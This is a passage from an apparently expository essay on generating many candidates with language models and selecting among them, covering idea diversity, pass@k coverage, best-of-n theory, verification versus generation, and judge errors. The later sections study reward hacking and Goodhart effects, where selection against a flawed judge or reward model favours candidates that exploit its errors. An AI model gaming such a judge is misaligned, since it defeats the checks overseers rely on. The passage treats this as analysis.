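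| Setting | Creativity | Utility | Originality | Non-obviousness | Equivalent number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information | 0.530 ± 0.043 | 0.571 ± 0.041 | 0.955 | 0.713 ± 0.012 | 91 |
| Full information, same prompt | 0.462 ± 0.045 | 0.524 ± 0.043 | 0.926 | 0.609 ± 0.015 | 79 |
| Analogies | 0.429 ± 0.049 | 0.508 ± 0.050 | 0.914 | 0.492 ± 0.037 | 75 |
| Other fields | 0.369 ± 0.052 | 0.531 ± 0.045 | 0.871 | 0.263 ± 0.020 | 61 |
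| Plain request | 0.117 ± 0.025 | 0.530 ± 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.104 ± 0.015 | 17 |

Withholding information clearly made the proposals less obvious. Its effects on utility and creativity are uncertain, because the error bars overlap for both the utility scores (0.571 and 0.524) and the creativity scores. Both settings used the same models and tasks, so comparing them task by task might measure the differences more precisely than these error bars suggest.

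The result for the plain request does not fit the theory well. It produced the equivalent of only 17 ideas, compared with 79 for the full-information prompt, yet the best programs from each were about equally useful. Utility is the only one of the three factors that depends on running the program. Single batches therefore provide good evidence that less information makes ideas more unusual, but only weak evidence that it makes the best idea work better.

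Most of the variety probably comes from the prompt in the first two rows, which tells the model to search a named scientific field for a mechanism to transplant. With that prompt and the full task description, originality was 0.926, compared with 0.598 for the plain request. Withholding information raised it by only another 0.029.

Why might less information help at all? Xu and colleagues offer a simple model. Let $a_i$ be how closely idea $i$ is associated with the task, and let $\lambda$ be how strongly the description pulls the generator towards closely associated ideas. The probability of idea $i$ is then

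$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\lambda a_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda a_j}}$$

Suppose there are three ideas, with associations of 2, 1 and 0. When $\lambda$ is 0, each has a probability of one third. When $\lambda$ is 2, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. The extra information therefore makes the best idea about 2.6 times as likely if it is the first one, but about twenty times less likely if it is the third.

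The argument about the best result therefore also requires that better ideas be less closely associated with the task, an assumption Xu and colleagues state. This assumption is plausible for a research problem on which people have already tried the obvious methods, but would be a poor one for a textbook problem.

### How blind was it?

"Blind" in this experiment means that the models had little information about the task. They still had everything they had learned in training, and even the short descriptions gave them some information. Proposals made this way are less coupled to the task than usual, but they are not undirected in the biologists' sense.

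The second step was not blind, because the prompt for writing the program contained the full task and existing baseline methods. The model could therefore adapt a far-fetched mechanism to suit the problem. This looks much like the experiments on chance clues by Seifert and colleagues, with the first step supplying the clue and the second the prepared mind. Kronfeldner could cite the result in support of her view as easily as Simonton could for his.

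Xu and colleagues had people with PhD-level training check the two scores that came from models. For originality, five researchers compared 150 pairs of proposals. They agreed with the model on 84% of the pairs it had judged to express the same idea, but thought that 27% of the pairs it had judged different also expressed the same idea. The originality scores are therefore probably too high, though this may not affect the comparison between settings if the errors are similar in each.

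Five researchers rated the non-obviousness of 150 successful proposals without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings correlated moderately with the model's scores (0.56). On a scale from 1 to 5, proposals from the limited-information method averaged 3.64 and those from the analogy prompt 2.97, which supports the ranking of those two methods. However, only a model judged the more important comparison, between limited and full information.

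### A selector that learns from earlier tests

The other half of the study concerns selection. Running every program is expensive, so Xu and colleagues trained a fairly small language model to read the task and a candidate's code and give the candidate a score. They trained it on 40,733 proposals that they had already tested, by comparing the top 5% with a sample of the rest. For a top candidate with score $s_i$ and an ordinary one with score $s_j$, the penalty was

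$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.05 when the top candidate's score is 3 higher, and about 3.05 when it is 3 lower. Training reduces the total penalty, so the selector learns to score strong candidates well above the rest, but it doesn't have to rank the ordinary ones correctly.

The selector discarded half of 5,783 new proposals and kept 82% of the top 5% by utility, compared with the 50% that random selection would have kept. This raised the share of top proposals in the pool from 5% to about 8%. The selector did much better than general-purpose models that Xu and colleagues simply asked to judge the code. Showing these models four similar proposals with their results made no significant difference.

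However, the selector was trained on the same 12 tasks it screened, with about 3,400 tested proposals per task on average. The finding is good evidence that past results on a problem help predict future ones, but it doesn't show that the selector would work on a new problem, where the saving would be most useful.

Xu and colleagues then added both halves to SimpleTES, an existing system that searches in rounds, and ran it on five of the tasks with the model Kimi-K3. The final score improved on all five, rising from 0.906 to 0.918 on the gene task and from 0.629 to 0.679 on spotting unusual records in data tables. The winning gene program borrows a method that chemists use to find the easiest path from one arrangement of atoms to another. The program treats each gene's activity as heat spreading through the tissue and measures how far the path bends from that of pure noise.

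The system also needed fewer tests to reach the old final score, but that count excludes the tests used to train the selector. A complete search produced 1,600 proposals, while the selector was trained on an average of more than twice that many earlier results per task. Someone starting without those results would have had to run more tests to train the selector than it saved.

This objection does not apply to the limited prompt, which needs no earlier results. On the two tasks where Xu and colleagues tried each half separately, the limited prompt alone improved the final score. This result is better evidence of the prompt's usefulness than the single batches are, though it comes from only two tasks and one model.

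### When the candidates are all alike

A selector can only return an idea that is in the pool. If 80 of 100 candidates use the same idea, the selector is choosing between that idea and whatever is in the other 20. Repetition can still be useful. A hundred versions of the calendar function may share a sound approach but contain different bugs, which gives the test suite something to choose from. But if the approach is wrong, every version that uses it will fail, and selecting among them won't help.

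In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are. They gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, repeating each request 50 times. Software turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so pooling several models may add less variety than one would hope.

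Those numbers are less alarming than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. Answers that express different ideas in response to the same request already score about 0.7, because they share a topic and a style. Some sameness remains after allowing for this, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

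Directly counting ideas avoids the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the figure is not typical. It may also partly reflect human habit, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds a comparison with human answers to the same prompts, and reports widespread sameness across 23 models and 13 languages.

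The same caution applies to research ideas. Shen and colleagues asked three models for solutions to research problems and pooled 150 solutions for each problem. They used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set from how similar the items are. The score was 5.81 for a plain request and 8.34 for a request to look in other fields. But if every pair of 150 solutions had a similarity of 0.7, the score would be only about 8, even if no two solutions shared an idea. So the low scores alone don't show that there were only six or eight ideas. A simple count found 86 to 98 distinct solutions among the 150, so there was some repetition.

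Models also repeat *kinds* of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given. The comparison also mixes generation with selection, since authors and reviewers had already rejected many human ideas, while the models' ideas were unfiltered. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain by reviewers' selection alone.

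Models from different companies can favour the same idea. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), researchers asked Claude and Gemini 300 times each for novel combinations of three research ingredients. Both models chose sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of neural networks, more often than any other ingredient. It appeared in 43% of Claude's combinations and 26% of Gemini's.

Some of the narrowing happens between the training text and the model. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares the two for OLMo, an open model. About 71% of the two-word sequences in the training text were distinct, compared with 57% in text sampled from the model's own probabilities. Variety of wording is at best a rough guide to variety of ideas, but the result suggests that a model's output is narrower than the human writing it was trained on.

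Better prompts recover some of the variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Shen and colleagues' analogy prompt raised the Vendi score to about 16. Human judges found the analogy prompt's solutions more novel than those from the other-fields prompt 78% of the time, and considered 67% of the analogy prompt's solutions a reasonable approach to the problem.

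It is easy to generate varied ideas if their quality doesn't matter. In *The Alien Space of Science*, picking the ingredients at random gave the most varied combinations. But random combinations are less likely to make sense, so the selector has to reject far more bad candidates.

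## What an error-free selector can add

Suppose the selector accepts every good candidate and rejects every bad one. The outcome then depends only on the generator and the number of candidates, so we can calculate the most that selection can achieve.

A candidate with a probability $p$ of being good has a probability $1-p$ of being bad. If the draws are independent, all $n$ candidates are bad with probability $(1-p)^n$. Coverage, the chance that at least one is good, is therefore

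$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An error-free selector will find a good candidate if there is one, so coverage is also the chance that the user gets a good answer. For the calendar function, with a hit rate of 3% and 100 candidates, that chance is 95%.

| Hit rate | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
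| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $p$ is small, coverage depends almost entirely on the product of $n$ and $p$. Improving the generator a thousandfold therefore raises coverage about as much as drawing a thousand times as many candidates. Drawing $1/p$ candidates gives a 63% chance of success, and drawing three times that many gives 95%.

Selection adds nothing where $p$ is zero, and practically nothing where $p$ is one in $10^{50}$, because no one can generate enough candidates to expect a hit. This limit applies to language models even though they usually give every possible text some probability and so would, in theory, eventually write any program.

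### Coverage over many tasks

Much of the later work on coverage builds on *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). *Large Language Monkeys* drew up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and competitive programming, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The models it tested are now long out of date.

They estimated coverage for $k$ attempts, a measure called pass@k, by drawing a larger number $N$ of answers and counting the correct ones, $C$. The chance that a random choice of $k$ answers includes at least one correct answer is

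$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

With three good calendar programs in 100, for example, ten attempts would succeed about 27% of the time.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH, a set of competition problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
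| All eight Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80, while one attempt with the stronger GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

The Pythia models' hit rates were probably below 3 in 10,000 on most of the problems, since a problem with that hit rate would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. The hit rates behind the zeros in the last row could still have been above zero.

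The 57% needs more caution, because an attempt on MATH counted as correct if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that very large numbers of attempts will produce right answers by accident when there are few possible answers. For instance, if the answer is a whole number below 1,000, then 1,000 random guesses will include it 63% of the time. Some of the small Pythia model's success may be accidental in this way. Accident is a much less likely explanation for the SWE-bench Lite result, since a random edit is unlikely to fix a bug.

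Coverage rose smoothly in most of these experiments, often by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. Under the formula for a single task, coverage goes from 10% to 90% as attempts grow only about 22-fold, but measured coverage kept rising as attempts grew 10,000-fold.

This happens because tasks differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a quarter of the tasks have a hit rate of 1 in 10, a quarter 1 in 100, a quarter 1 in 1,000 and a quarter 1 in 10,000. Ten attempts at each task solve 19% of them, 100 attempts solve 43%, 1,000 solve 68% and 10,000 solve 91%. Each tenfold increase takes another group from mostly unsolved to mostly solved, so the total rises steadily even though each group changes quickly.

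Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this happens. For a large number of attempts $k$, the share of tasks still unsolved is often close to a power law,

$$1-\text{coverage} \approx c\,k^{-b}$$

where $c$ and $b$ are constants. They proved that, under mild conditions, the share follows this law only if the number of very hard tasks does too, with the density of tasks at hit rate $p$ proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero. On 128 MATH problems, each problem's failure rate fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts, while the average followed a power law.

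The problem-by-problem check matters because a smooth average can have other causes. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a similar curve in two ways, from a mixture of easy and hard problems and from attempts that are not independent.

Under a power law, the last few tasks take many attempts to solve. If $b$ is 0.5, halving the number of unsolved tasks takes four times as many attempts. On a single task, by contrast, doubling the attempts cuts a 10% chance of failure to 1%. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) note in *More Bang for the Buck* that $b$ is commonly below 1, so a system that works on one task until it succeeds may use all its attempts on a hopeless one. They prove that if nobody knows which tasks are hard and attempts are independent, the best policy is to try every unsolved task once, remove those that were solved, and repeat.

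Putting the average hit rate into the coverage formula is also a mistake. In the example with four groups, the average is 2.8%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts will solve 94% of tasks, but the true figure is 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using the average always overestimates coverage when hit rates vary and there is more than one attempt, and shows that coverage levels off at the share of tasks whose hit rate is above zero.

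### The best of many, and the value of spread

Often candidates are not simply good or bad but better or worse, and an error-free selector returns the best one. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best of $n$ candidates will then be, on average, $m_n$ standard deviations better than a typical one, where

$$m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\;n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

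Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a candidate falls below $x$. The formula adds up the cases in which one of the $n$ candidates is at $x$ and the other $n-1$ are below it. The result is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore adds about 1.7 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to a million adds only about 1.6.

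A generator whose quality varies more gains more from selection, because the gain is measured in standard deviations. For example, a steady generator might have an average quality of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, while an erratic one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 12.

| Candidates | Steady generator's best | Erratic generator's best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
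| 100 | 72.5 | 80.1 |
| 1,000 | 76.2 | 88.9 |

The erratic generator does better once $m_n$ exceeds the difference in averages divided by the difference in standard deviations. Here that is 10/7, or about 1.43, so it takes nine candidates. The exact numbers depend on the bell curve. The extra spread must also include better candidates as well as worse ones, so a generator that is erratic only because it sometimes produces nonsense gains nothing from it.

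Something similar happens with pass-or-fail tasks when developers train a model by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards its successful attempts. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With eight attempts at each problem, a trained model solved 78.7% of them and the untrained model solved 63.8%. With 128 attempts, the untrained model was ahead, 91.4% to 88.4%.

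Training can raise a model's average hit rate but lower its average coverage if it raises the hit rate on some problems and lowers it on others. On a single problem, a higher hit rate always means higher coverage. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 10% on each of two problems, and training changes this to 90% on one and zero on the other. The average chance of success rises from 10% to 45% with one attempt, but falls from 99% to 50% with 50 attempts.

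Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for this explanation. After training on mathematics, models usually scored higher with one attempt but had lower coverage with 1,024, especially on mathematics. On 240 questions from six sets, the average number of different strategies in a sample of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The trained model used some strategies that were absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. However, a strategy that the untrained model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases, so the untrained model may already have been able to produce many of these strategies.

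Training doesn't always narrow coverage. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle where the untrained model rarely succeeded, training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. *Deep Dense Exploration* also presents a modified training method that produced a model that beat both of the others on GSM8K at every number of attempts from 8 to 128. A developer who plans to select from many candidates should therefore measure coverage instead of choosing the generator with the best single-attempt score.

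### The information limit

There is also a limit on how far selection can steer the outcome towards any particular candidate. A text can only win if the generator produces it, and $n$ draws are at most $n$ times as likely to include it as one draw is. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a single draw gives the text $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ is the probability that $y$ wins, then

$$\pi_n(y)\le n\,\pi(y)$$

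Selecting one of $n$ candidates can add at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing from 1,000 candidates adds at most about 10 bits, and choosing from a million adds at most about 20. Each further bit requires twice as many candidates.

A random password of eight lower-case letters contains about 38 bits of information. If a program generates a million random strings and the selector accepts only the exact password, the chance of success is about 0.0005%. If the selector instead scores each string by how many letters are correct before the first mistake, the best of the million will usually have four. Even though the selector stores the whole password, one choice among a million strings can convey only about half of that information. The remaining letters of the winning string are random.

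The limit applies to a single choice, so a system that searches in rounds can add more information each time it selects.

Best-of-n sampling rarely favours one particular text, so researchers usually measure how far it moves the generator's whole distribution. They use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the change in probability over the winning texts:

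$$D=\sum_y \pi_n(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Many papers give its value as

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.40 for 10 candidates and 5.91 for 1,000. These values use natural logarithms and come to about 2.0 and 8.5 bits.

To derive the formula, we replace each candidate with its rank $u$, the share of the generator's output that it beats. The rank of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging its logarithm gives the formula. This assumes that no two candidates tie.

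Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality as earlier papers had claimed. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n sampling returns the good one with probability $1-2^{-n}$, so selection can at most turn an even chance into a certainty. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of candidates increases.

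The formula is accurate when the generator rarely produces the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 100 candidates and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the formula gives 3.6, with an error of at most 0.02. Long answers from a language model easily meet this condition because they almost never match word for word. But 100 differently worded programs may contain only two or three ideas, and selection can then change the distribution of *ideas* much less than the formula suggests.

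They also prove that the best of $n$ candidates beats a fresh draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Without ties, each of the $n+1$ candidates is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh draw wins $1/(n+1)$ of the time. Nine candidates then give a 90% win rate, so a high win rate shows little about how much better the selected candidate is.

### Is checking easier than finding?

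An error-free selector is useful only if checking candidates takes less work than finding the answer another way. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute.

Computer scientists make this idea precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems a computer can quickly solve, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but have no method that always solves them quickly. In late November, Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated the question as open in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Days earlier, Anthropic and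 OpenAI had each released a proof of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers have considered this conjecture a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The gap between checking and finding is clearest for explicit constructions. The Jacobian conjecture said, roughly, that if a map made of polynomials is reversible close to every point, it is reversible as a whole. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Checking it takes two calculations. The first shows that a certain determinant is always −2, which makes the map reversible close to every point. The second shows that three different points all land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map as a whole is not reversible. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of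 an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their computer-checked version of the proof to the day of the announcement.

Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that for the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 of its coefficients have to be zero. The map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. In the coverage formula, the hit rate for random polynomials is so low that even an instant, error-free check would not help.

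Formal proofs show the same gap on a larger scale. In November 2026, Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. At one line per second, a person would need more than six months without sleep to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes.

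People do some of the work in such a check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements, the first being that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had settled that in advance. The software can also have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number that people found in Lean's checkers in 2026 with the help of AI. But several independently written checkers accepted this proof, including some that are formally verified, so an error is extremely unlikely.

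Other examples are less convincing. Wei says that a large website such as Instagram takes a team years to build, but anyone can quickly check that it works. A visitor can see that the pages load, but not whether the site is secure or easy to maintain. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches for faults that the tests had missed. An answer key can also make checking look easier than it is. A program that has the answer to a mathematics problem can grade attempts instantly, but somebody had to solve the problem first.

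John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not, in general, easier than producing one. He says people get the opposite intuition from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes running. Anyone can write one, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

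The user can still insist on a program that plainly halts and reject any that is too complicated to judge. This keeps the selector free of false positives, but it also rules out some good candidates, so the $p$ in the coverage formula becomes the chance that a candidate is good *and* easy to check. If 30% of a model's programs are secure but only one in 100 of those is simple enough for a reviewer to be sure, the effective hit rate is 0.3%. Reaching a 95% chance of success then takes about 1,000 candidates instead of nine.

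Security is hard to check because it is a claim about every possible attack. Showing that a program has a hole takes only one example, which a reviewer can test. The Riemann hypothesis is also a claim about infinitely many cases, so nobody could confirm it by testing them one at a time. A proof would give reviewers a finite series of steps to check instead. The best way to make a reliable selector for such claims is therefore often to ask the generator for evidence along with the answer.

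That is not possible for every quality people care about. In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth contrasts this view with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. By Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks that checking is generally easy, so people can safely delegate work. As evidence against this, Wentworth points to household goods, which often have faults their buyers never notice. For example, no quick test reveals whether a chair that feels comfortable in the shop will give its owner a bad back.

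## What selection does when the judge makes mistakes

A judge that passes or fails each candidate can reject a good one, or it can accept a bad one, which is a *false positive*. Let $s$ be the probability that the judge accepts a good candidate and $f$ the probability that it accepts a bad one. With a hit rate of $p$, a share $ps$ of all candidates are good and pass, and a share $(1-p)f$ are bad and pass. The share of accepted candidates that are good is therefore

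$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a test suite passes every good program and 1% of the bad ones. If 1% of generated programs are good, 10,000 programs will include about 100 good ones, which all pass, and 9,900 bad ones, of which about 99 pass. About half of the accepted programs are then good. If only 0.01% of generated programs are good, about one good program passes along with 100 bad ones, so only about 1% of the accepted programs are good.

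| Hit rate | $f$ = 10% | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if a system draws $n$ candidates and picks at random among those the judge accepts, its chance of returning a good one is

$$\frac{ps}{a}\left(1-(1-a)^n\right)$$

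where $a=ps+(1-p)f$ is the acceptance rate. The part in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts anything at all. More candidates bring it closer to 1 and change nothing else. With a hit rate of 0.01% and an $f$ of 1%, the system succeeds 0.6% of the time with 100 candidates, 1% of the time with 1,000, and still 1% of the time with a million. An error-free judge would almost certainly find a good program among the million.

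Writing the result as odds separates the generator's contribution from the judge's:

$$\frac{\text{good accepted}}{\text{bad accepted}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s}{f}$$

Passing the test suite above multiplies the odds that a program is good by 100. A stricter suite that passes half of the good programs but only 0.1% of the bad ones multiplies them by 500. It needs about twice as many candidates to find a good program, but people can trust its results more. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the software that checks answers to mathematics benchmarks often recognises only some of the valid ones, and rejecting valid answers does little harm when there are many candidates.

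Rejecting a correct candidate does more harm when there are few candidates. Iyengar analysed an AI agent's attempts at real software problems, with a language model judging its patches. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems. Discarding every patch that the judge rated less than 50% likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%, because some of those patches were correct and there were no others to replace them.

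### Weak generators and limited tests

False positives matter most when the generator is weak, because few of its candidates are correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, using models that are now outdated. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The original tests for each set served as the judge, and much larger test suites, which played no part in the selection, showed which programs were correct.

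Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so those models could not have matched that single attempt however many programs they wrote. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

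Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a user should allow if a wrong program does damage. A correct program earned 1 point, no program earned 0, and a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. At that penalty, an accepted program is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. For a weak model and a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts.

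The best number of candidates was often below 10, but wrong programs accumulated much more slowly with the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Most of the difference between strong and weak models came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Although $n$ is absent from the formula, there is still reason to stop early because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have a hit rate of 50% and half have a hit rate of 0.1%, and the tests pass 1% of wrong programs. After one attempt at each task, nearly all the accepted programs are for easy tasks, and only 3% are wrong. If the system keeps trying until every task has an accepted program, 46% are wrong, because the later ones are almost all for hard tasks.

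Iyengar reports that, across 17 models, the chance that a *wrong* program passes HumanEval's original tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the finding about weak models. Iyengar describes the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their study measured a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is correct 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass. About 17% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model is correct 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch, probably because the programs are nearly right.

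It follows that $f$ depends on the generator as well as the tests. A developer who replaces the generator has to measure it again.

### The winner's curse

Best-of-n sampling ranks candidates by score, so there is no single false-positive rate. Suppose that the error in a candidate's score has nothing to do with its true quality, and that both follow a bell curve. If a candidate's score is $x$ above average, its expected quality is above average by

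$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,x$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the two are equal, half of the winner's lead is real and the other half is error.

If quality and the judge's error each have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring candidate out of 100 has a score about 3.5 above average and a quality about 1.8 above average. An error-free judge would have picked a candidate with a quality 2.5 above average. Even with 1,000 candidates, the noisy judge's pick is only about 2.3 above average in quality.

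Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In the bell-curve case, the winning candidate's score overstates its quality, but selection still helps, and it helps more as the number of candidates grows.

If the candidates hardly differ, the winner's entire lead can be error. Suppose 1,000 programs would each answer exactly 50% of all possible questions correctly, and a developer scores them on 100 questions. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best program will score about 66%. Its expected score on 100 new questions is still 50%. If the first test had used 10,000 questions, the winner would have scored only about 51.6%. Developers who choose among many agent designs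 on a small benchmark face this problem, as do laboratories that test many hypotheses at once.

### Rare, enormous errors

The bell curve is a favourable assumption, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens otherwise. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call the distribution of an error $e$ *heavy-tailed* if, for every $t>0$,

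$$e^{\,t x}\,P(\text{error}>x)\to\infty \quad\text{as } x\to\infty$$

A judge's errors are *heavy-tailed* if large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise, as with the bell curve. When a score is the sum of a light-tailed quality and a heavy-tailed error, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error.

Kwa and colleagues prove two results about selecting candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. If the error has a heavy enough tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, raising the threshold brings the selected candidates' expected quality back down to the average for all candidates, so extreme selection achieves nothing. If the error has a light enough tail, such as that of a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases expected quality without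 limit.

For example, let quality follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let the chance of an error above $x$ be $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. Among 10,000 candidates, about one has an error above 100, while quality is rarely more than 4 from the mean, so the candidate with the largest error nearly always wins. The winner's quality is on average about 0.3 above the mean with 100 candidates, and only about 0.03 with 10,000.

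Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two real reward models gave to ordinary text from a language model roughly followed a bell curve. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though they don't prove it. The independence assumption is a bigger worry, since Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the term "heavy tail" differently. It limits scores to between 0 and 1, and a "heavy tail" there means that many candidates score close to 1.

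### When more candidates make the result worse

If the judge's errors depend on the kind of candidate, selection can do harm. Suppose a judge ranks 99% of a generator's candidates perfectly, with scores from near 0 for the worst to near 99 for the best. The other 1% are worthless, but a flaw in the judge gives them the highest scores.

| Candidates | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
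| 10 | 81 |
| 100 | 36 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 |

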